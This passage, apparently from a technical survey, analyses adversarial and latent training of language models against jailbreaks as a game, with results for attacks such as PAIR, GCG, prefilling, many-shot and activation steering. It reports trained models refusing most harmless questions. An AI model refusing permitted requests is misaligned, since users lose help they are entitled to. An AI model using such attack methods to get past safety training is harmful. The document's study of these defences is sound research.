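Casper and colleagues tested the untargeted version on images and text. They planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen misbehaviour, then trained the models further on clean data with perturbations. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack absent from training. Latent perturbations improved this trade-off 68% more than input perturbations. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was only 1.1%. In some configurations, adversarial training of either kind made a language model more responsive to its trojan.

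Sheshadri and colleagues tested the targeted version against jailbreaks. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B in percent. Prefilling means writing the start of a harmful answer for the model, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
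|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling succeeds | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot attack with GCG succeeds | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Training included none of these text attacks, so resistance to activation perturbations largely carried over to prompts. Ordinary refusal training made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, while training with perturbations made it less vulnerable. The researchers still found successful attack prompts by hand.

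Liu and colleagues later compared this latent method with Self-RedTeam and found that it made models refuse many harmless questions. On XSTest's harmless questions, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. With Self-RedTeam, the two models answered 94.8% and 96.4%. The latent method did stop more attacks. WildJailbreak's disguised prompts succeeded 13.8% of the time on Llama and 22.8% on Qwen, compared with 19.2% and 48.4% for Self-RedTeam. But a model that refuses nearly every harmless question is of little use, and Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also fell, from 24.7% to 9.7%.

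The same Llama model still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it had not learned to refuse everything. The wording of the training requests likely explains the difference from XSTest. XSTest's questions are short and contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. The harmful requests in latent training are also plainly worded. The model is trained to refuse everywhere within a distance ε of such a request, and a harmless question in similar words may well lie inside that region. WildJailbreak's long, elaborate prompts probably lie further away.

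Sheshadri and colleagues measured 99.8% compliance on harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful ones. This result and the finding of over-refusal come from different models and different questions, so both can be right. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned the size of the perturbations for each experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method is sensitive to such choices, particularly which layers the adversary attacks, whereas Self-RedTeam transferred from Llama to Qwen with the same settings. If so, careful tuning might avoid much of the over-refusal, but a developer would have to repeat it for every model.

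More recent work aims to reduce the computation required. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) updates a small set of parameters instead of all the weights. Its tests cover classifiers built from language models, and it leaves open-ended conversation to future work.

### Layers as time steps

Of all the ways to train a language model against an adversary, this one comes closest to the disturbance game. Write hₜ for the activations after t layers, Fₜ for the correction that the next layer computes, θₜ for its weights and wₜ for the perturbation. Then

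hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + Fₜ(hₜ, θₜ) + wₜ.

Training against perturbed activations has the form of the scalar system x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw. Layers correspond to time steps, activations to the state, weights to the controller, and perturbations to the disturbance, which is added to the state at some layers. A game of one prompt and one reply lacks most of this structure.

The analogy to differential games predates latent training of language models. *You Only Propagate Once* (2019) describes adversarial training as a differential game in discrete time, with the network's layers as the steps, and *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) develops the same view. In both papers, the adversary perturbs only the input. Both use Pontryagin's maximum principle, which defines a function called the Hamiltonian at each layer and gives conditions that the best weights and the worst perturbation must satisfy. With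 this approach, searching for the worst perturbation takes less computation. Because the perturbation enters at the first layer, a program can improve it several times using that layer alone, without running the whole network each time.

Every solution satisfies Pontryagin's conditions, but other points may satisfy them too. The conditions also describe only one path through the layers, while Isaacs's equation gives the value at every state. Showing that a network satisfies Pontryagin's conditions therefore does not bound its worst-case loss.

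### The gain that a bound would need

The proof for the scalar system can be adapted to layers. Suppose that for each layer someone finds a function Sₜ of the activations such that

Sₜ₊₁(h + Fₜ(h, θₜ) + w) ≤ Sₜ(h) + γ²|w|² for every h and every w,

and that the last of these functions is the loss itself. Adding up the inequalities over the layers gives

loss ≤ S₀(h₀) + γ² Σ|wₜ|².

This is an attenuation bound, where S₀(h₀) corresponds to the starting term Px₀² and γ is the gain. If the adversary perturbs four layers by at most ε each, the loss cannot exceed S₀(h₀) + 4γ²ε².

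Nobody has computed such a gain for a language model of useful size. In the scalar system, Sₜ was always Px², and one equation determined P. A transformer's layers are nonlinear, and the inequality must hold for every possible set of activations, which includes thousands of numbers at each position of the prompt. It must also be rechecked after each weight update.

A cruder method calculates an upper bound on how much each layer can magnify a difference between two states, then multiplies these bounds together. A perturbation at layer 8 of a 32-layer model passes through 24 more layers. If each layer magnifies a difference by at most 10%, the perturbation grows by a factor of at most 1.1²⁴, or about 10. If the bound is 50% per layer, the combined bound is about 17,000, which is too large to be useful even if the real effect is small.

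*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) includes a gain in its guarantee, but for a controller that intervenes while the model generates text. The paper models errors in that intervention as a disturbance of size at most δ. The disturbance can lower the rate at which the safety margin changes by at most Lδ, where L is the largest gain in the region where the guarantee applies. The designer therefore requires that rate to be Lδ higher than would otherwise be necessary, or 0.2 higher if L = 2 and δ = 0.1. The result assumes that L is finite and that the disturbance enters only where the controller acts. A jailbreak prompt may violate the second assumption.

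*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) also treats layers as time steps. It shows that common steering methods amount to proportional controllers, which correct in proportion to the current error. It adds a term that accumulates errors across layers and another that dampens rapid changes, as in the standard industrial controller. The design has no opponent, so it does not include a worst case either.

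### What the inner search leaves out

H-infinity design gives a rule for the worst disturbance, w = −0.8834x, that applies at every state. Latent training finds a separate perturbation for each example, which is little help in predicting the perturbation for the next example.

In a single pass through a network with fixed weights, a fixed list of perturbations can do whatever a rule that reacts to the state could do, because the pass has no randomness. The difference matters once the model starts to write, because the model draws each word at random. Sheshadri and colleagues' perturbations act only on the positions of the request, so they cannot depend on what the model has written, whereas someone who continues a conversation after a partial refusal can respond to it.

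A more serious gap is that the search may miss the worst perturbation. For example, if δ is a single number between −1 and 1 that raises the loss by δ − 2δ³, a search that starts at 0 and climbs will stop at about 0.41, where the loss has risen by 0.27. At δ = −1, the rise is 1. The search gives a lower bound on the worst case, but a guarantee requires an upper bound. More steps would not help in this example, although a search that also started from other points could find the worse perturbation.

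Latent training also caps the length of the perturbation instead of penalizing it in the objective. In the scalar system, that change was enough to make the order of moves matter.

### A computed bound for transformer training

A result by Akman, Saldi and Yüksel (2026) does include an explicit constant for how strongly the layers can magnify a disturbance. *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* treats training itself as a control problem. The layers are again the time steps, and each layer's weights are the control. The state is the distribution of token vectors in a sequence, together with their positions. They use the whole distribution because attention combines information across positions, so each vector's next value depends on all the others. The cost is the squared distance between the distribution that leaves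 the last layer and the correct one.

The adversary in this game does not touch individual layers. It chooses the data distribution, which must lie within a distance ρ of the training sample. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The trainer picks the weights that do best against the worst such choice. Akman and colleagues prove that these weights exist and that, if the true distribution lies within ρ of the sample, their average cost on it satisfies

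cost on the true distribution ≤ lowest possible training cost + Lρ.

They do not show that the trainer and the adversary could swap the order of their moves, but a guarantee does not require this. In the scalar system, the starting term, 33.97x₀², is the counterpart of Lρ because the adversary changes only the input to the first layer.

The explicit constant L grows exponentially with the number of layers. It contains a factor of at least √2 per layer, or at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536 for a 32-layer model. The cost can never exceed D², where D is the largest possible distance between two distributions of token vectors. By the formula for L, the bound for this model is below D² only if ρ is less than D/131,000. If one example in 100,000 from the true distribution lies at distance D from everything in the training sample, the true distribution is already farther than that from the sample.

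The paper also proves a bound on the error from finite training data, but the bound requires an enormous amount of data. The method rounds token vectors to a finite list, and the number of examples must grow with the number of distinct rounded distributions. For sequences of ten tokens, with ten possible vectors each and probabilities rounded to hundredths, the bound requires on the order of 10¹¹⁷ examples.

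Akman and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires bounded weights and a training method that uses backward calculation on the rounded model instead of the usual gradient descent. They warn against reading it as a guarantee for an arbitrary transformer. They also prove the same upper limit on error for robust weights as for ordinary ones, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer robust training. The cost function doesn't measure harm, either. Even a tight bound would cover only the average over a distribution of data, while a jailbreaker can send the same bad prompt every time.

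### From activations to prompts

Even if someone proved a useful bound for every perturbation of length ε, it would cover jailbreaks only if real jailbreak prompts produced activations within that distance of the training activations. The bound could also include activations that no prompt can produce, since a limit that holds for a larger set holds for every smaller set inside it. Casper and colleagues see these extra activations as an advantage because they think an adversary not limited to text can expose failures that a search over prompts would miss.

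It is hard to define the distance between a jailbreak and the plain request it disguises. The request might have 10 tokens and the jailbreak 200, so most positions in the jailbreak have no counterpart in the request. The perturbations in latent adversarial training don't change the number of tokens.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that activations perturbed by steering almost never exactly match those of any prompt. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

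1. A model can read only finitely many prompts, so the activations that prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space.
2. The squared distance between a steered activation and any one of these points is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that mathematicians call real-analytic.
3. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Mishra and colleagues show that it is not zero everywhere. With random starting weights, an exact match therefore has probability zero, and ordinary training does not change this.

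The result covers commonly used steering vectors, which are differences between average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one position, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

If a prompt produced activations very close to the steered ones, the model would probably behave in the same way, even without an exact match. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of whether prompts can come that close to future work, but their experiments suggest that the gap between prompted and steered activations is not tiny. They steered three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and searched the whole vocabulary for a token that would reproduce the steered activations. The search failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly recovered the original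 prompt, which the model handled normally.

In another experiment, the researchers compared the activations produced by a jailbreak with those produced by steering. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a harmful request preceded by up to 64 examples of a compliant chatbot. At 32 and 64 examples the attack often worked, but the model's activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The jailbreak and the steering vector led to similar answers through different activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes the related point that interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not produce the same internal state.

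Mishra and colleagues also used 572 harmful requests to compare a steering attack with a text attack that forces the reply to begin with "Here". The figures are success rates in percent, based on a search for refusal phrases.

| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

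The trained model resisted the text attack completely but still gave way to steering, even though it had been trained against pushes on its activations. Steering acts on every position, including the reply, and may push harder than the training adversary could. The result does not count against the method's purpose, since Casper and colleagues state that they do not aim to resist attackers with access to the activations. It does show that resistance within the training limit is little evidence of resistance to larger or differently placed pushes. A proof that covers only pushes within the limit would not apply to a jailbreak prompt that moves the activations outside it.

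### Simulated jailbreaks

*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) tries to make the perturbations more like the effects of jailbreaks. It builds on a technique from a 2024 post, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. That technique searches for perturbations of an early layer that change later activations as much as possible. The search needs no examples of bad behaviour, yet some of the perturbations it finds override safety training.

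The ICML paper adds perturbations of this kind to the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, to simulate jailbroken activations. An inner step looks for the simulations that the current defence handles worst. An outer step trains a small steering function that pushes such activations back towards refusal and leaves those of harmless prompts alone. Training uses no jailbreak prompts. Attack success was mostly below 5% across three models and six families of jailbreak.

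The paper also measures how much of the space of real jailbreaks the simulations cover, and reports that coverage rose during training as attack success fell. According to Papernotes' *Steering Beyond the Support*, an online summary, the researchers find the main directions in which the activations of one jailbreak family vary, then compute the share of a simulated activation's squared length that lies along them. For example, if the only main direction is the first axis, the activation (3, 4) has a coverage of 9/25, or 36%.

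A bound on how badly the defence can fail requires every real activation, including those from attacks nobody has written yet, to lie in the region that training protects. As described, the coverage measure would give 100% even if all the simulations were copies of one point in the right subspace, however far the real jailbreaks were from it. Coverage is therefore a useful sign that the simulated attacks resemble the real ones, but it does not provide that bound.

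According to Papernotes, conventional latent adversarial training stopped attacks almost as well as the new method. It cut Llama 3 8B's average harmfulness score under attack from 14.9 to 5.1 on a 100-point scale, and the new method cut it to 4.0. The two methods differed more in usefulness, measured as average accuracy on three tests minus the rate of wrongful refusals. The original model scored 56.5, the new method 46.5 and latent adversarial training 23.5. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding of over-refusal, though the drop is less extreme. The new method still refused between 16% and 23% of harmless borderline requests.

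The summary also reports results for attacks that adapt to the defence. On Mistral 7B, the average score rose from 7.1 under standard attacks to 12.6 when GCG optimised its suffixes against the defended model, and to 15.5 when the attack was also designed to weaken the steering function. The undefended model scored 63.3. Ciphers and other encodings may produce activations that the simulated perturbations cannot reach.

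## Whether gradient training reaches an equilibrium

A saddle point protects the defender only if training reaches it. An H-infinity designer computes the saddle point exactly by solving the Riccati equation, whereas language-model developers adjust weights along gradients and hope to end up near it. The linear-quadratic game, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, is the most favourable test of whether this works. Under standard conditions, any pair of linear strategies at which both players' gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, so if training converges to such a pair, it has found an equilibrium, but it may not converge.

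### Two failures on the scalar system

Zhang and colleagues ran Pinto and colleagues' alternating scheme on the scalar system x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w. With a penalty weight of γ² = 2.0736, the saddle-point controller is u = 5.4957x. Both players used exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise.

The first run starts from no disturbance and u = 4.6x, which stabilises the undisturbed system but fails the bounded real lemma's test. The adversary trains first, searching over pushes of the form w = −Lx. From x = 1, the total payoff is

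(1 + 4.6² − 2.0736L²) / (1 − (0.63 + 0.15L)²).

| L | Each state as a multiple of the last | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 102.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |

The payoff rises with L until L reaches about 2.47, where the state stops shrinking and the total becomes infinite. An adversary that follows its gradient therefore destabilises the system before the controller updates. Smaller steps do not prevent this, as Zhang and colleagues found instability even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

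The second run starts from u = 6.6x, which does meet the target of γ = 1.44, so a worst disturbance exists. This controller overcorrects, making each state −0.27 times the last. The worst disturbance, w = 2.56x, increases the overshoot to −0.65 and raises the payoff from 48.1 to 54.1. The controller then trains against this disturbance, which is held fixed. Because the disturbance pushes positive states down and negative states up, it does part of the controller's work, and training lowers the controller's gain. The payoff is 12.5 at u = 5x and 4.6 at u = 4x. At lower gains it turns negative, because the formula subtracts the energy that the adversary uses, and the adversary uses more when the state is larger. At about u = 2.92x the payoff reaches minus infinity and the system no longer settles. Two fully trained best responses in a row have ruined a controller that was robust at the start.

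### A start and an update rule that converge

Zhang and colleagues fix both problems with a double loop. After each small step by the controller, the adversary starts again from no disturbance and solves its problem completely. They prove that if the first controller is robust in the sense of the bounded real lemma, and the step size is below a limit that depends on that controller, every later controller is also robust and the sequence converges to the saddle point. After N steps, the error bound is proportional to 1/N.

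With the largest permitted step size, the controller that starts at u = 6.6x moves to 5.78x after one step, 5.66x after two and 5.53x after five. Its worst-case payoff from x = 1 exceeds the saddle-point value of 33.97 by 20.1 at the start, 1.0 after one step and 0.4 after two.

A controller that fails the robustness test needs to be made robust before adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues started from u = 4.6x, which fails the test, and lowered the worst-case ratio directly until it met the target at about u = 4.95x. After that, training converged even when the players alternated single gradient steps. Most of their other schedules, including simultaneous updates, also worked from robust starts, but some with several adversary steps per controller step did not. They don't establish exactly which starts the simpler schedules need.

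Nothing in the prompt game can grow without limit in this way, because the rewards are bounded and there is no state that could diverge. But training too long against a frozen opponent is still a hazard. Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC's alternating updates as simulating best-response dynamics, the procedure that failed in the second run. A faithful double loop would train a new attacker to its optimum after every defender update. Self-RedTeam makes about 200 updates in two to four hours. If each new attacker needed a run of that length, training would take 400 to 800 hours, and nobody could confirm that any of the attackers was optimal.

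The starting point also matters in adversarial training, as it does in differential games, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker first, before the defender can dominate.

### Games without the linear structure

For language models, a stationary point need not be an equilibrium, and gradient training can fail to reach an equilibrium even in games where every stationary point is one. In one such game, the payoff is xy, and one player chooses x to make it small while the other chooses y to make it large. The saddle point is (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates replace x by x − 0.1y and y by y + 0.1x, which multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √1.01. Players that start at distance 1 circle the saddle point and are 1.64 away after 100 updates. If they take turns instead, their path stays on a loop of roughly constant size. The filter that could screen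 for role-play or for translation but not both is in a game of this kind, with x and y measuring how far each side leans towards one disguise.

The average payoff over one loop is zero, which is also the value of the game. So when the success rate of a large model's attacker levels off, the pair may have converged, or each side may be relearning strategies it used a few hundred updates ago.

Since developers fix a defender's weights before attacks arrive, a weaker notion than Nash equilibrium may be the right target. In *What Is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2020), Chi Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Michael Jordan define a local minimax point. Roughly, the attacker has no better reply nearby, and the defender cannot gain from a small move if the attacker can make a small adjustment in response. For example, (0, 0) is such a point when the defender chooses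 x to minimize −x² + 4xy − 2y² and the attacker chooses y to maximize it. The attacker's best reply to x is y = x, which makes the payoff x², so the defender should stay at 0. If the attacker is frozen at y = 0, the payoff is −x², and the defender gains by moving in either direction. The point is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and a defender that trains against a frozen attacker moves away from it, although small simultaneous gradient steps do converge to it. Jin and colleagues show that when the attacker learns much faster than the defender, gradient training is stable only at local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases.

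For a large model, a local minimax point would cover only attackers whose weights are close to the trained attacker's. It would not cover a program such as GCG, or a person who invents a jailbreak.

Even a local equilibrium can be hard to find. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2021), by Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis, covers smooth payoffs with linear constraints on the two players' joint choices. Points where neither player gains much by a small move always exist if the allowed move is small enough. Finding one is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The paper also proves, without unproven assumptions, that a method which can only query the payoff and its gradient sometimes needs a number of queries exponential in the number of variables, the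 steepness or curvature of the payoff, or the required accuracy. For a single loss, by contrast, gradient descent meets the same local standard in a number of steps that does not depend on the number of variables.

The hard payoffs in that proof are contrived, so the theorem does not imply that language-model training will fail. It does mean we can't assume by default that training two networks for longer in a game with constraints will bring them near a local optimum, as we reasonably can when training one network on one loss.

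Adversarial training may never converge, even for a linear classifier. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues proved this for alternating best responses in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023), although the game has a single equilibrium in non-random strategies and that equilibrium is robust. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, and the adversary may shift it by up to 0.5. The adversary can reverse the signs of the two averages, so the classifier reverses the sign of its weight. The adversary then shifts the feature the other way, the classifier reverses its weight again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

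1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight.
2. The adversary shifts the first class down by 0.5, to −0.3, and the second class up to 0.3.
3. The classifier retrains on the shifted data and makes the weight negative.
4. The adversary reverses its shift, to 0.7 and −0.7, and the classifier makes the weight positive again.

At the equilibrium, the adversary shifts each class by only 0.2, which makes the feature uninformative, and the classifier ignores the feature. Neither player reaches this equilibrium by responding as strongly as it can.

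A language-model pair could cycle in the same way over, say, fictional framing. The attacker puts harmful requests in stories until the defender refuses requests framed that way. It then puts harmless requests in stories to provoke refusals, until the defender answers such requests again. At an equilibrium, fictional framing would not indicate whether a request was harmful.

### One model in both roles

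In Self-RedTeam, one set of weights plays both sides, and La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attacks. They calculate that a gradient step on the defender's objective alone changes the attacker's objective, to first order, by the step size times the inner product of the two objectives' gradients. When the gradients are aligned, they write, improving the defender also improves the attacker. They conclude that the two roles become consistent with each other instead of testing each other.

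The formula as written does not support this. The attacker's objective is the exact negative of the defender's, and both depend on the same weights, so the two full gradients are opposites and the aligned case cannot occur.

Separating the roles' contributions repairs the argument. Let g_D be the direction in weight space that most improves the defender against the current attacker, and g_A the direction that most improves the attacker against the current defender. Training moves the shared weights along g_D + g_A. The table gives the first-order changes per unit of step size.

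| Change in | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| New defender's score against the old attacker | \|g_D\|² + g_A·g_D | \|g_D\|² |
| New attacker's gain against the old defender | \|g_A\|² + g_A·g_D | \|g_A\|² |
| Score when the new versions meet | \|g_D\|² − \|g_A\|² | \|g_D\|² − \|g_A\|² |

If the two directions conflict, so that g_A·g_D is negative, sharing weights holds both players back by the same amount. Sharing doesn't affect the score between the new versions, so training curves don't show that both players were held back. This agrees with La Malfa and colleagues' claim that sharing can reduce the pressure on the defender.

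Whether the directions conflict depends on the instructions that tell the model which role to play. The derivation omits these for simplicity. If a model stored its behaviour under each instruction separately, g_A·g_D would be zero and the problem would disappear. Real networks reuse weights across instructions, so g_A·g_D could be positive or negative. Learning to disguise requests may help the model recognise disguised ones, while a growing reluctance to produce harmful text hurts the attacker. The refusals by Self-RedTeam's Llama model in the attacker's role suggest a conflict, but the Qwen models almost never refused. The main experiments in *The Attacker in the Mirror* compare finished models and do not measure g_A·g_D.

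Those experiments include cross-play, which matches players from different training runs. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded for Self-RedTeam and for the anchored method, which uses separate adapters.

| Attacker | Target | 3B models | 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Untrained Qwen | 18 | 9 |
| Anchored | Untrained Qwen | 35 | 24 |
| Self-RedTeam | Anchored defender | 6 | 6 |
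| Anchored | Self-RedTeam defender | 17 | 18 |

The anchored attackers are clearly stronger, as the repaired argument would predict. La Malfa and colleagues also conclude that the shared-weight defender is markedly more permissive, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the 3B match, the shared-weight defender cut the stronger attacker's success from 35 to 17, while the anchored defender cut the weaker attacker's success from 18 to 6. At 7B, the shared-weight defender cut success from 24 to 18 and the anchored defender from 9 to 6, and a difference of three requests in 100 could easily be chance. The gap may also partly reflect the attackers' styles, since the anchored 7B attacker wrote longer stories, with prompts averaging 251 tokens compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam's.

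### What the stabilisers do

Developers use several devices to keep these games from diverging, and the payoff xy shows what some of them can achieve.

A penalty for drifting from a starting point damps the rotation. Suppose the penalties are 0.05x² for x and 0.05y² for y. The distance from the saddle point then shrinks to 0.61 after 100 updates at the same step size of 0.1, instead of growing to 1.64. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both use KL penalties of this type, and Liu and colleagues apply theirs at every token. But the penalty also moves the equilibrium. If the saddle point were at (1, 1), the penalised players would settle at about (1.09, 0.89). AdvGame's penalised defender similarly keeps a small chance of harmful replies.

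If the players circle the saddle point at a steady distance, the average of their positions is close to it, so a developer could release an average of past versions. AdvGame instead uses running averages of both models to write the training examples that the latest models learn from. On the payoff xy, responding to an opponent's lagging average makes the spiral widen faster, because each player reacts to where the other used to be. Yet running averages made a large difference to AdvGame's robustness. Paulus and colleagues' explanation is that learning from the newest model's own output overfits to recent changes, which is a problem of noise, not rotation. It is also unclear how much the averages lag. Paulus and colleagues call their constant of 0.95 a decay rate, which suggests an average over roughly the last 20 versions, but their equation gives the newest version 95% of the weight.

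Separate adapters make g_A·g_D, the dot product of the two roles' gradients, irrelevant because each role has its own weights. They don't prevent gradient training from circling the equilibrium, which happens with the payoff xy even though one player controls only x and the other only y.

Training against a pool of opponents addresses the circling more directly, because a defender that keeps facing old attacks is penalized for forgetting them. *DACE* defines forgetting as the average rise in success rate when previously successful attacks are replayed against the current defender. To limit it, the method keeps an archive of successful attacks, with counts of each one's recent successes and failures. It shrinks old counts every round and samples attacks that are dangerous or whose danger is uncertain. In its own cross-play, no attacker from an earlier round succeeded more than 1.88% of the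 time against a later defender.

Wallace and colleagues found a similar pattern in a controlled version of GPT-Red's training. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender patched a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. This doesn't look like cycling, because later attackers were almost uniformly better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. In a true cycle, a late attacker would do badly against some of those versions.

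### Why lone attackers repeat themselves

The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained alone against a frozen defender relied on one tactic for most of its prompts, while Self-RedTeam's attacker kept using several. Game theory predicts this collapse, because some single move is always a best response to a fixed opponent, and mixing moves is necessary only when the opponent can adapt. The lone attacker turned unrelated seeds into variants of "disinformation campaign" prompts, and the share of its rewrites that kept the seed's intent fell to about 60%. The starting model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was 24.74 on Self-RedTeam's prompts and 8.62 on the lone attacker's. Odd wording raises perplexity just as a new strategy does, so the number of tactics is better evidence of strategic variety.

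*DACE* measures variety on a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and rewards the attacker for filling neglected cells. In the last 15 training steps, its attacker reached 88% of the 120 cells, while MAGIC's reached 46%. The entropies, which also reflect how often each cell occurs, are much closer, equivalent to about 32 equally common cells for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. So the reward produced many rare attacks without making the typical mix much broader, although the archive was broader, equivalent to about 74 equally common cells.

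The variety of an attacker's attacks doesn't reliably show how close it is to an equilibrium, since all attacks fail equally against an ideal defender. Variety still matters because it affects which of the defender's mistakes training can find.

### Success rates during training

Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC's attackers and defenders from different training stages against one another on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved first, then the defender caught up and the success rates stabilised. They interpreted this as the game reaching an equilibrium. The later *DACE* paper, which shares several authors with MAGIC, contains evidence against that interpretation. It reports these success rates, in percent, for attackers on 600 plain harmful requests.

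| Attacker | Four unseen defenders (average) | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7 | 16.3 | 5.3 |

MAGIC's attacker had become worse than an untrained model, including against the defender it trained with. Against that defender, its success rate was 3.8%, compared with 10.5% for an untrained model and 16.3% for DACE's attacker. The two players were therefore not at an equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching strategy, and the low success rate came partly from a weak attacker.

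The DACE pair also fails this test. Its attacker is strong against other models, so the paper reasonably credits the defender for the attacker's low 5.3% success rate. But the untrained attacker did nearly twice as well against that defender. In both pairs, a higher success rate on harmful requests is not exactly a higher payoff for the attacker, because its training reward also counts refusals of harmless requests and, in DACE, variety. Still, a safety guarantee concerns the success rate on harmful requests.

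*CHASE* shows that a levelling-off can be ambiguous. Over three rounds, its defender's average harmfulness score under five held-out attacks fell from 0.272 to 0.162 to 0.115. The second drop was less than half the first, as convergence would suggest. Meanwhile, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but the convincingness of the answers it extracted fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The defender's shrinking gains could mean that few weaknesses remain, or that this attacker can no longer find the serious ones.

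*AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender for AI agents, ended with a higher attack success rate. Its final attacker succeeded 92.59% of the time against the original Qwen3-8B agent and 49.82% against the final defender. The second figure may be the best an agent of this size can do, or training may have stopped early. It is impossible to tell which from a success rate between two trained players.

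### Exploitability

Exploitability, the measure that Ma and colleagues tracked in their Red Teaming Game, gives the distance from equilibrium. If V(A, D) is the defender's average score, it is the two players' total gain from switching to best responses:

max over D′ of V(A, D′) − min over A′ of V(A′, D).

Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. For the payoff xy, with x and y both between −1 and 1, it equals |x| + |y|. At (1, 0) the payoff is 0, which is the value of the game, but exploitability is 1 because the y player could raise the payoff to 1 by moving to y = 1. Exploitability therefore detects circling that the payoff doesn't show. For safety, the most important term in exploitability is the defender's score against the worst attacker.

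In practice, a researcher freezes the defender, trains a new attacker against it from scratch, and records how much better the new attacker does than the old one. Swapping the roles gives the other half of the measurement. Ma and colleagues estimated both halves in their paper *Red Teaming Game*, also titled *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023).

*Profit is the Red Team* (2026) estimates something close to the attacker's half in economic games, using prompt search instead of training. In ultimatum bargaining, one side proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Against six fixed target models, the search raised the attacker's average surplus by 18.85 to 44.50. The targets often accepted deals that were worse for them than refusing. The search may miss the best prompt, so the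 largest possible gains could be higher.

Every estimate of this kind is likewise only a lower bound, because the new attacker's training may circle or stop at a local optimum, and its weights may be unable to represent the best attack. Running more attackers from different starting points can raise the estimate but doesn't give an upper bound. In the scalar system, the controller's half of exploitability was exactly 20.1 for u = 6.6x, because an equation gives the worst disturbance.

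The choice of permitted attackers matters as much as the quality of the search. AdvGame's own attacker, given ten attempts per request, succeeded 11.3% of the time against AdvGame's Qwen defender, while GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time. The pair could still be close to the equilibrium of its own game, because that game penalizes the attacker for every nat by which it departs from readable text, and GCG's strings would incur a very large penalty. Real attackers do not face that penalty, so a pair could have zero exploitability under AdvGame's rules and the defender could still fail one time in four against GCG.

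GPT-Red's result of under 4% against GPT-5.6 is also not a best-response test. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The closest available test would train a new attacker against the frozen GPT-5.6 with comparable computing power, and its result would still be a lower bound on the success of the best possible attacker.
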